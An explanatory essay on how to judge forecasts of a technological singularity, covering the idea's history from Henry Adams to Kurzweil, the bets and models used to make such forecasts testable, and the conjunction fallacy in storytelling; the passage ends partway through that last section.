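# How to assess forecasts of a technological singularity

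## What singularity forecasts claim and how to state one so that it can be judged

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating technological progress transforms human affairs beyond prediction or control. In most current versions, the progress is in artificial intelligence (AI), and people can no longer keep up once machines take over the work of building better machines. A singularity forecast is a claim that such a point is coming, often in a stated year. The word comes from mathematics and physics. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, where it has no value, and general relativity has one at the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite and the theory breaks down.

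Forecasts like that of a technological singularity are older than computers, and from the start they have tended to give a definite year for a vaguely described event. The first step in assessing one is therefore to write it down in a form that a later reader could mark right or wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the world's coal output, counted as usable power, which he said had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. Starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving it every ten years, he got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered close enough. He projected the same rate forward and concluded that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

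Five years later, Adams gave a formula and dates in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He split history into phases, each moving at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasting the square root of its length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the end would come in about 2025. Adams called the difference to the last phase negligible. Its length changes only from about four years to four and a half, but the end date moves by about a century.

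A worse problem is that the result depends on the unit of time. Taking the square root of 300 years gives an electric phase of about 17 years, but taking the square root of the same period in months (3,600) gives 60 months, or five years. The predicted event could also hardly fail to happen, since Adams allowed that it might be a long stationary period or a change as surprising as water turning to vapour.

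The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark includes neither a date for the singularity nor a mechanism that would produce it.

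The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists this one as falsified, which is a little harsh because Good claimed only a better than even chance. His forecast is better stated than most later ones because it includes an event, a deadline and a rough probability.

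Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present use. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his 1983 statement as the first in print to call the coming singularity inevitable. Vinge thought that nobody could yet predict the route to it and that the route did not much matter. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he described three routes: steady acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and competition, because no one would want to come second in building superhuman machines.

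The best-known dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who set out his case in books published in 2005 and 2024. He derives them from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology as a whole improves exponentially, and he describes the singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. According to RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a Russian news profile, he predicts that AI will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, by 2029. He expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the early 2030s and connect the cortex to the cloud. He dates the singularity itself, a deep and disruptive transformation of human capabilities, to 2045.

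### One word, nine meanings

Adams, Good and Kurzweil were plainly not forecasting the same thing. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the making of better technology
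- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still
- emergence of superintelligence
- prediction horizon: change is so fast, or minds so far beyond ours appear, that nobody can see past a certain point
- phase transition: a new form of organisation takes over, for instance when posthumans or machines succeed humanity
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises the payoffs and the instability together until there is a crisis
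- inflexion point: growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, and the singularity is the moment when speeding up turns into slowing down
- infinite progress: some rate of progress goes to infinity by a finite date, which few people, if any, find plausible

Sandberg's main groups of singularity definitions are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. Any of these might be local or global, and might take hours or generations. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines fits best in the phase transition category, although Sandberg places Kurzweil under accelerating change.

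A forecast can come true in one of these senses and fail in another. Suppose some technology doubles in power every two years. It grows 32-fold in ten years, which is accelerating change, but there is no prediction horizon because anyone who trusts the trend can calculate that figure in advance. Superintelligence, in turn, doesn't need acceleration. Sandberg describes a case he calls linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence is a + bt, starting at a level a far below X and rising by b every year. The machines eventually pass X. People notice differences near their own level more easily than differences far below it, so this steady climb looks to them like a sudden jump.

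Of these senses of "singularity", only the inflexion point implies that progress slows down afterwards. Someone who announced a singularity in Good's sense would expect progress to speed up over the following decade.

Kurzweil's forecast mixes several senses of "singularity" that are hard to reconcile. He holds that people today cannot imagine life after 2045, which is a prediction horizon. But he also describes digital minds that avoid death by copying themselves and, according to Fisher and Severini, an intelligence that spreads out from Earth and saturates the universe. If the horizon is real, those descriptions are guesswork. The different senses also make the forecast hard to judge. If in 2045 machines do nearly all research, the economy doubles every few years, and hardly anyone has a brain implant, then change has accelerated and Good's intelligence explosion has quite possibly happened,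 but the merger of humans and machines has not. Whether "the singularity" has arrived would then depend on whose definition is used.

### Five things to write down

It helps to write down a forecast's event, date, probability, conditions, and resolution criterion before weighing any evidence. The resolution criterion is the observable outcome, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true.

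To specify the event, a forecaster has to choose one of Sandberg's meanings of "singularity". The date should be a deadline, such as "by the end of 2045", because people can dispute which years count as "around 2045". Forecasters most often leave out the probability. Kurzweil gives 2045 without one, so a critic who wants to declare him wrong in 2046 will still have to guess whether he meant 60 per cent or 99.

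The conditions attached to a forecast can leave little of it to judge. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom softened Vinge's claim of inevitability by making the outcome depend on whether present trends in technology continue and whether superintelligence proves feasible. This caution is reasonable, but accepting that superintelligence is feasible means accepting a good part of the conclusion, and if the trends do not continue, the forecast has not been shown wrong. A conditional forecast should therefore state how to tell whether its conditions held, and whether it is void or counts as a failure if they did not.

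The resolution criterion is the hardest of the five. There are a few real ones to learn from.

### A conversation, a growth rate and a calendar

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, on Kapor's prediction that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor 2002, *Bet 1*). Alan Turing's 1950 paper left most of the test's details open, including how long the conversation should last, and the two men settled them in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each hold typed interviews with one computer and three humans, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.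 Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

The rules also cover unusual cases. They define a "human" as a person whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether from inside or outside the skull, and they don't allow a "computer" to contain biological neurons. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member settles anything the rules leave open. For example, a test session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify whether the computer has to pass one of them or all.

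In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor said he bet against because people never put much of what they know about human experience into words, so a machine could not learn it from books. The evidence since then goes against him, at least for short conversations. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then chose which one was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a humanlike character, they chose it 73 per cent of the time. Without the character, they chose it 36 per cent of the time, according to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026). Jones and Bergen later extended the chats to fifteen minutes, and people took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of them.

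The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test are eight times as long as a fifteen-minute test, and the extra length may matter. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes a well-known two-minute version because such short exchanges do not expose weaknesses in long-term coherence and abstract reasoning. It does not make the same criticism of an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, which used five-minute chats. The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posted it as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent.

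As a criterion for a singularity, the bet may also measure the wrong thing. Interrogators in the experiments tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do. A machine could therefore win Kurzweil his bet without accelerating technological progress, while one that transformed physics could lose it by failing to pass as human.

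The obvious criterion for accelerating change is a threshold for growth in the world economy, but world output is awkward to bet on because statisticians assemble it from national accounts of very uneven quality. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others chose to bet on one country instead. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person in the United States is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarter up to one year earlier. The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent. Presumably that side thinks the chance is higher and the other side thinks it is lower.

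Most of the bet's terms are meant to prevent someone from winning by accident. Growth is measured from the previous peak, because an economy that shrinks by 14 per cent and then recovers has grown by 16 per cent from its low point. Only human beings count in the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems. If a published figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors wait for the statistical agency's third estimate. If the agency abandons the series, an arbiter decides.

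Even so, the bet's criterion doesn't match the claim. The title has "AI-driven" in it, but the condition for winning doesn't require AI to be the cause, so a boom with some other cause would count. Growth of 12 per cent a year for five years would make the average American 76 per cent richer, far more than the country has ever experienced in peacetime, yet the fast-growth side would lose. It would also lose if AI went through an intelligence explosion inside a few companies and the rest of the economy didn't feel the effects until 2035, or if the explosion ended in a catastrophe, in which case no one would collect on the bet.

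People who expect an intelligence explosion often describe it as years of AI progress packed into months. This is the closest description to what Good had in mind, because it concerns the feedback loop itself rather than its effects. Such a forecast needs a measure of progress, a baseline rate and a time window. The baseline has to be set in advance, because choosing it afterwards can largely determine whether the forecast counts as correct. Suppose the measure is efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing. If efficiency had been tripling every year, "five years in six months" would mean a 243-fold gain in six months. If it had been doubling, the same forecast would require only a 32-fold gain.

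Using efficiency as the yardstick creates problems. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that recent models use efficiency because intelligence is so hard to measure, and that they strictly describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. A criterion based on efficiency could miss a system that became much more intelligent without becoming cheaper to run. It could also be falsely triggered by a single discovery that produced a huge one-time gain, so it should require the faster pace to last. Companies also own most of the data, so outsiders can't look up the efficiency of an unreleased AI model as they can output per person.

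### Rewriting Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil's most famous claim is that by 2045 humans will have merged with machines and their intelligence will have increased a millionfold. This claim makes a good exercise because it is vague in an ordinary way.

The first step is to define the event. Kurzweil describes a connection inside the brain, so "merged" should mean that implants link the brain to outside computers. If it meant only that people think with the help of computers, it would have happened long ago. Under the definitions he agreed to for the Turing test bet, a person already counts as enhanced if an external computer boosts their intelligence.

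To judge Kurzweil's forecast, we need to specify how many people "humans" means. Doctors already implant electrodes in some patients, but Kurzweil means something much more general than medicine. A modest reading would be one million users in the United States with no medical need for the device.

A fair test of the gain in intelligence should compare people who have implants with people who use the same AI system on a screen. If the merger adds anything, the implant users should do better on problems new to both groups. Outscoring people who work with pencil and paper would not show this, because the implant may only be relaying the AI system's answers.

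Kurzweil gives no probability, and nobody else can supply it for him. Here 70 per cent will stand in for whatever he would say. As for conditions, the most likely excuse for failure is a legal ban, so the claim should settle in advance what a ban would mean. The result might read:

> By 31 December 2045, at least one million people in the United States with no medical need will be using an implant that links the brain to outside computers. By the same date, the median user in a published trial will have outscored nine in ten adults who use the same computers through a screen. The probability that both will happen is 70 per cent. A legal ban counts as failure. A panel of one member from each side and a third chosen by those two will judge the forecast by the end of 2046, using the regulator's records and the trial.

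This forecast could be proved wrong, but it is much weaker than the original. Outperforming nine in ten adults is far short of a millionfold gain, and the thresholds are arbitrary, so 900,000 satisfied users would count as a miss. The forecast excludes other countries and any technique that works from outside the skull. It could come true in a world otherwise much like this one. Most of all, it omits the original's sense that life afterwards would be beyond imagining.

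A forecaster can recover some of that by adding companion claims, one for each sense of "singularity" they mean. A growth threshold could represent the disruption. The prediction horizon may be testable too. Every January, a panel of forecasters could answer the same kinds of question about the coming year, to see whether their accuracy falls to that of a crude rule such as "nothing will change". If the horizon is closing in, their lead over the rule should shrink. Kurzweil expects robots in the capillaries in the early 2030s, which offers an earlier check on the merger. A forecaster who rejects all these substitutes and offers no others probably doesn't have a forecast.

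### The case for dropping the concept

According to one philosophical argument, all this work to repair the concept of a singularity is wasted, and the concept should be abandoned. The argument is a trilemma: "singularity" has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense, or no sense.

A singularity is literally a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A well-known 1996 sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to describing one. In it, AI systems double in speed two years after reaching human level. Because they now do the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Such infinities probably never occur in nature, so a literal singularity is a product of the mathematics.

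In its metaphorical sense, "singularity" means a radical transformation that technology brings about fairly soon. The usual argument for it is that progress has long been accelerating and will keep accelerating for decades. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't settle whether progress will keep accelerating or level off. If singularity believers give up both the literal and the metaphorical sense, the word means nothing, and no observation could show their claim to be false. Adding further senses doesn't help, because anyone can rescue a word by letting it mean whatever they like.

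Almost nobody disputes that real quantities don't become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects them to; they expect the model to stop matching reality at some earlier time. Sandberg quotes a similar view, that a singularity in a model is an idealisation that indicates an abrupt change of regime. Ord stresses that reaching infinity would require the time per round of improvement to shrink towards zero, which physical limits would probably prevent. But if no doubling in Yudkowsky's sketch can take less than a month, the systems are still more than 260,000 times faster by the end of the fifth year. The lack of an infinity doesn't settle whether anything like this could happen.

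Defenders of the trilemma reply that forecasters cannot use the literal sense of "singularity" for drama and then call it a metaphor when someone asks about infinity. This objection applies to the common practice of fitting a curve, finding the year in which it goes to infinity, and announcing that year as the date of the event, even though it is the one year for which the model cannot be right.

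The argument is not enough to defeat forecasts that use "singularity" in the metaphorical sense. Existing data fit two futures for most interesting forecasts, which is a reason to give this one a moderate probability but doesn't make it empty. In the growth bet, for example, an exponential and a logistic curve may fit the data equally well up to 2026, but the bettors will still be able to check whether output per person passed the 15 per cent mark by the end of 2033. The forecast could also hold even if growth eventually levels off. As Ord notes, the ceiling may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case most of what people hope for or fear would happen on the way up. The objection does show that anyone who claims acceleration will continue has to explain why, because the curve alone can't support that claim.

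The charge of meaninglessness fails against all the rewritten claims, because the implant forecast, the growth bet and the Turing test wager can each turn out false by procedures fixed in advance. But an eliminativist, someone who wants to get rid of a concept, can fairly point out that none of them needs the word "singularity". Making each claim testable largely meant replacing that word with something else. What the word had added, the idea of something unimaginable and uncontrollable, could not be put in testable terms.

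The argument is a fair objection to the word "singularity" but a weak one to the forecasts, because its supporters concede that machines of superhuman intelligence could arrive even if the concept is nonsense. Good was writing about those machines. Dropping the word would make it hard to discuss a literature that uses it throughout. It seems enough to treat it as a label and ask each forecaster what they mean by it.

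## Finding what a forecast rests on: story, trend, mechanism or opinion

Most singularity forecasts that give a date take it from a trend, usually in computer hardware. Stories describe what life will be like around that date, but they are rarely the source of it. To get from the trend to a date, forecasters nearly always have to judge how much computing power would amount to a singularity, and that judgement is the weakest part of most of these forecasts.

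A forecast can rest on a story, a trend, a mechanism or an opinion. A story relates imagined events in order. A trend is a measured quantity extended into the future. A mechanism specifies what causes what, so that anyone can work out what would follow if a cause changed. An opinion is a judgement whose grounds the forecaster can't fully write down. Each needs different checks. For example, measurements of computer chips can refute a claim about chips but have no bearing on a hunch.

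### Sorting predictions by type and method

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, devised a scheme for sorting predictions about AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, then tried it out on five well-known cases. They count any statement that narrows down the future as a prediction, so "if X, then Y" and "X is impossible" both qualify. Their scheme has four types of prediction:

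- timelines and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000"
- scenarios, by which they mean conditional claims: if somebody builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow
- plans, which promise that a given method will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer
- issues and metastatements, which concern obstacles or the field as a whole, such as the claim that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology first

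Separately, they sort predictions by how the forecaster reached them:

- causal models, which derive an outcome from the factors that produce it
- non-causal models, which extend a pattern without explaining it, as Moore's law does for the number of transistors on a chip
- the outside view, which groups similar cases and assumes that the new one will follow the same trend
- philosophical argument
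- expert judgement
- non-expert judgement, which includes experts speaking outside their own subject

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately leave storytelling off the list of methods. "A story is neither a prediction nor evidence for some particular future," they write about Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which a woman called Molly talks about her life over the coming century. They do find two testable claims in how the characters behave. The first is that people will see feelings in machines quite unlike themselves, which they consider solid because people have long attributed feelings to trees and storms. The second is that humans and AI systems will get on socially over the long term, which they consider doubtful.

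A single forecast can combine several methods. Kurzweil, for example, proposed a law covering the evolution of life, technology and computing. Grouping those subjects together is an outside view, and the law meant to explain them is a causal model. One of its main inputs, Moore's law, is a non-causal model. The forecast as a whole rests mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise, which doesn't extend to evolutionary biology.

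### Why an explicit model is worth more than a judgement

Armstrong and his co-authors prefer models because psychologists have found that expert performance depends mostly on the task. Experts judge well when a problem repeats, when it breaks into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. The arrival of human-level AI is a unique event, and people predicting it may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Experts also disagree widely about the date. When Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions, they could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of non-experts.

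In other fields, a simple formula often does better than the expert who supplied its criteria. Armstrong and colleagues therefore conclude that the best predictions probably come from models that split the problem into well-defined parts. A model also makes disagreement easier to handle, because two people who accept its structure can argue about the one number they dispute. If they only had conflicting hunches, they would have little to discuss.

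The formulas did well on repeated tasks, where researchers could count the errors, but nobody has measured how well formulas predict a singularity. A forecaster can also hide a hunch inside a model by choosing an input that produces the result they expect, so the preference for models should be moderate.

Credentials are a poor guide to forecasts that rest on judgement. Some of the best-qualified people alive wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They divided the problem sensibly but were badly wrong to expect that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. He was largely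 right about the following decades, although he went too far in suggesting that computers might be near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a careful reader, given the evidence available at the time, would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

### Three tests

Three questions help to find the basis of a particular forecast.

A reader can find the step that produces a forecast's date by starting from the year and working backwards. Much of a long argument may be about whether a singularity is possible, or what it would be like, and have no effect on the date. Sometimes the date comes from a survey, and then the respondents' own estimates need the same check. Fisher and Severini make this point about Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which rejects the trend arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on polls of experts instead. About 68 per cent of the respondents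 came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and many may have had those same trends in mind, in which case the poll results rest partly on trends too.

*Would the date move if the data had been different?* A reader can check this by halving a key measurement and redoing the calculation. If the date stays the same, the forecast doesn't depend on that measurement. This test resembles Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual resiliency check, in which they imagine a different history and consider whether a pattern would have survived it. An extra asteroid strike could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have stopped the Renaissance, so they reject Kurzweil's law as an account of all history. They find his computing trends much more resilient, because it's hard to think of a recent past in which industrial civilisation carried on but computers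 did not improve exponentially. A sound forecast should rest on a trend that would survive accidents of history, and its date should change when the measurements do.

A forecast told as a story can be tested by removing the dialogue, the named people and the imagined days, then checking whether a claim and a reason for it remain. A scene may contain a real prediction, as Molly's conversations do, but the prediction should not depend on the scene.

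### Four forecasts under the tests

The four forecasts in the table below come from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The 2026 paper, published in September, has many co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

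| Forecast | Words that carry the conclusion | What produces the date | Would other data move it? | What remains without scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" | "primarily the opinions of the writer" | Opinion | No way to tell, because no measurement leads to the date | The argument for an intelligence explosion, and an unsupported date |
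| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | "Based largely on this trend, I believe" | A hardware trend and a guess about software | Yes for hardware; the software delay has no number | The trend, and the claim that competition makes the event unavoidable |
| Kurzweil: singularity in 2045 | "I set the date for the Singularity" | A hardware trend and a threshold he chose | Yes, and so would another threshold | Prices of computing, the threshold, and a claim about brain research |
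| Chan and colleagues: AI progress ten times faster about 1.5 years after full automation | "if r stayed at these levels and no other bottlenecks emerged" | A causal model; no calendar date for the explosion | Yes, and some plausible values give no acceleration at all | Practically everything |

Good expects an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, but he doesn't derive that date from the figures in his paper. He estimates that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, that an artificial neuron would cost ten dollars, and that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. If the cortex had ten times as many neurons, a reader could work out that the machine would cost more, but not whether Good would still expect it before 2001. His argument that a machine able to design machines would set off an explosion is separate, and its strength doesn't depend on any date.

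Vinge's range depends on data. He reports a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain between 2002 and 2032. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about fifteen years and the larger one about fifty, so the disagreement about neurons alone moves the date from 2007 to 2042.

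Vinge also expected the software to take longer than the hardware, with "lots of false starts and experimentation", but he put no figure on the delay. The delay ought to push superhuman intelligence well past the date when hardware matches the brain, yet his range ends two years before the workshop majority's. To his credit, he said that if his forecast was wrong, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

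Kurzweil's 2045 date comes from a longer calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. He estimates that one human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all living human brains together about 10²⁶. He predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will equal all human brains combined. Kurzweil says this is not yet the singularity, because it does not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He thinks the expansion will be profound enough by the mid-2040s, when he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

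AI Impacts sees no reason why the event should happen at a billion. That number might do as an upper limit, by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but a threshold of one would bring the date forward by more than a decade. The growth rate is also odd, because the 2045 date relies on the trend itself speeding up. On the book's website, Kurzweil describes information technologies as doubling in power about every year, and at that rate a billionfold increase takes about thirty years. His figures for a year's production in the early 2030s range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹, so steady yearly doubling would reach the threshold between the early 2050s and the early 2060s. To reach it by 2045, the doublings would have to come every five to eight months.

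For the software, Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how intelligence works by reverse-engineering the brain. He supported this with the resolution of brain scanners, which he said was doubling every year, and thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. But scanner resolution measures how much detail researchers can see, not how much they understand, and AI Impacts notes that the book never works out how long the software would take. The language models that have since made machines much more capable came mainly from training on text, which was not part of this argument.

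Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts thus both join a measured trend in hardware to an unmeasured step from hardware to intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala call such forecasts "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguish grind, which is progress that comes reliably from money and effort, from insight, which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, unlike insight. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend to human-level AI treats the whole problem as grind, so they need to show that no new idea is necessary, which most don't do.

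Armstrong and Sotala use the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs insight. Mathematicians seldom predict when anyone will solve such a problem, even though they know exactly what they have to prove. Someone predicting human-level AI may not even know which insights are missing. But to the extent that AI systems can find new ideas when they have enough computing power, some of what used to require insight becomes grind.

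Chan and colleagues rely much more on a mechanism. They ask what would happen once AI systems do all the work of AI research, and the answer depends on r, which is the returns to added research labour divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. With their central figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. These inputs control the result. If the margin between the returns to labour and the growing difficulty of ideas were half as large, the same speed-up would take about 32 months. The estimates cover three fields of AI research, and for two of them the plausible range for r includes values below 1, which would mean no lasting acceleration.

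The model does not give a date for full automation, so Chan and colleagues use a trend measured by the evaluation organisation METR, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, research projects lasting several months would be within reach by mid-2028. They rightly do not add 17 months to that date to predict an intelligence explosion at the end of 2029, because completing many long projects is not the same as automating everything. They also assume that when an AI system becomes more capable rather than cheaper, it adds proportionally to the number of effective researchers. Nobody has measured this effect, and they themselves call the assumption "potentially questionable".

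### Is the dispute about technology or about history?

Fisher and Severini doubt that better models would end the argument. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't believe that it can or will. Strong transformationalists think the change inevitable, while weak ones think it likely. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the models or the speed, and strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden reject such forecasting or give it low priority. Fisher and Severini hold that the two camps differ mainly over the philosophy of history and the nature of technological change, and less over the technology. Anyone in the debate has to answer three questions, whether openly or by assumption:

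1. Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could we tell if we had built one?
2. What time frame is appropriate for predicting technology?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, keep a steady pace, or stagnate?

They think the answers to all three questions are "not liable to scientific proof". That seems right for parts of each question but too pessimistic for the rest.

In the debate over machine intelligence, the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer following rules could behave exactly like a person who speaks Chinese and still understand nothing. No experiment on behaviour could refute that argument. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it places no limit on what such a machine could do, and an intelligence explosion requires only that machines do the research, which can be measured. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research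 and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A sceptic can question how the company counts, but evidence could help answer that question.

The choice of time frame is more philosophical. Kurzweil traces his pattern back to the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. Data could help assess Acemoglu's limit, because comparing old forecasts made five, ten and twenty years in advance would show how quickly accuracy declines. But that comparison can't show whether the formation of the first brains belongs on the same curve as the price of microchips. The answer depends on a historical assumption, and Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge won't replace it.

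On growth, their own paper includes a measurable version of the question. They describe a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that delay them, and cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. They treat this as a problem for transformationalists, who they say would expect it to double. But Chan and colleagues, building on the same economic research, model how progress could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. This happens if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate, and r measures whether it would. Better data from AI companies could narrow the estimates of r considerably, but it couldn't establish that r will stay above 1 for long, and everyone agrees that physical limits must eventually bring it down.

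The claim that the debate is mostly philosophical fits Kurzweil's cosmic law well. It fits Chan and colleagues' argument rather badly, because a forecast about the next few years of AI research depends much less on a philosophy of history.

### A sceptical forecast under the same tests

Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, argues that anything subject to competition meets a natural limit and so follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to the spread of the internet and expected users to level off at around 72 per cent of the population.

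The three tests clearly show that Modis's forecast rests on data. He forecast a level instead of a date, and he got it from the fitted curve. Different adoption figures would have given a different ceiling, as Modis acknowledged when he called the result notional and allowed that later data could change it. The forecast contains no scenes or characters to remove. On these points he did better than Good or Vinge, but his number was wrong. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92 per cent and still rising. The tests identify what a forecast rests on, but a forecast based on real data can still be wrong.

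Internet use had to level off because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, but technology as a whole has no ceiling that we can know in advance. When Modis applies the same curve to human progress, he must therefore assume that the limit is close enough to matter. No measurement supports that assumption, just as none supports Kurzweil's step from hardware to intelligence. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, and has replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long it will take.

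## How fiction and storytelling affect singularity forecasts

Scenes and characters add no evidence to a singularity forecast, but many readers would find it less convincing without them. Details make a chain of events easier to picture, and people tend to take that ease as a sign that the events are likely. Logically, added detail should make a forecast seem less likely, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen, and a story can never be more probable than any one of its parts.

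Suppose a forecaster tells a story in five steps:

1. By the end of 2029, AI systems can do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. The companies that own them let them do it with little supervision.
3. Progress then speeds up instead of stalling.
4. Chips and electricity do not run short before the systems far surpass people.
5. By 2035 the effects have spread from the companies to the whole economy.

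If each step in a five-step story has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step quite likely can easily conclude that the ending is too, although the combined chance drops below a half at the fourth step. Small disagreements about each step also lead to large disagreements about the whole story, since someone who gives each step 90 per cent should give the story 59 per cent, and someone who gives each step 70 per cent should give it only 17 per cent.

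### The conjunction experiments

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people readily break this rule. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose the second answer.

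This error, the conjunction fallacy, became less common when the question changed but didn't go away. When another group was asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent still picked the longer one. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake. Doctors made it 91 per cent of the time on average when ranking a patient's possible symptoms.

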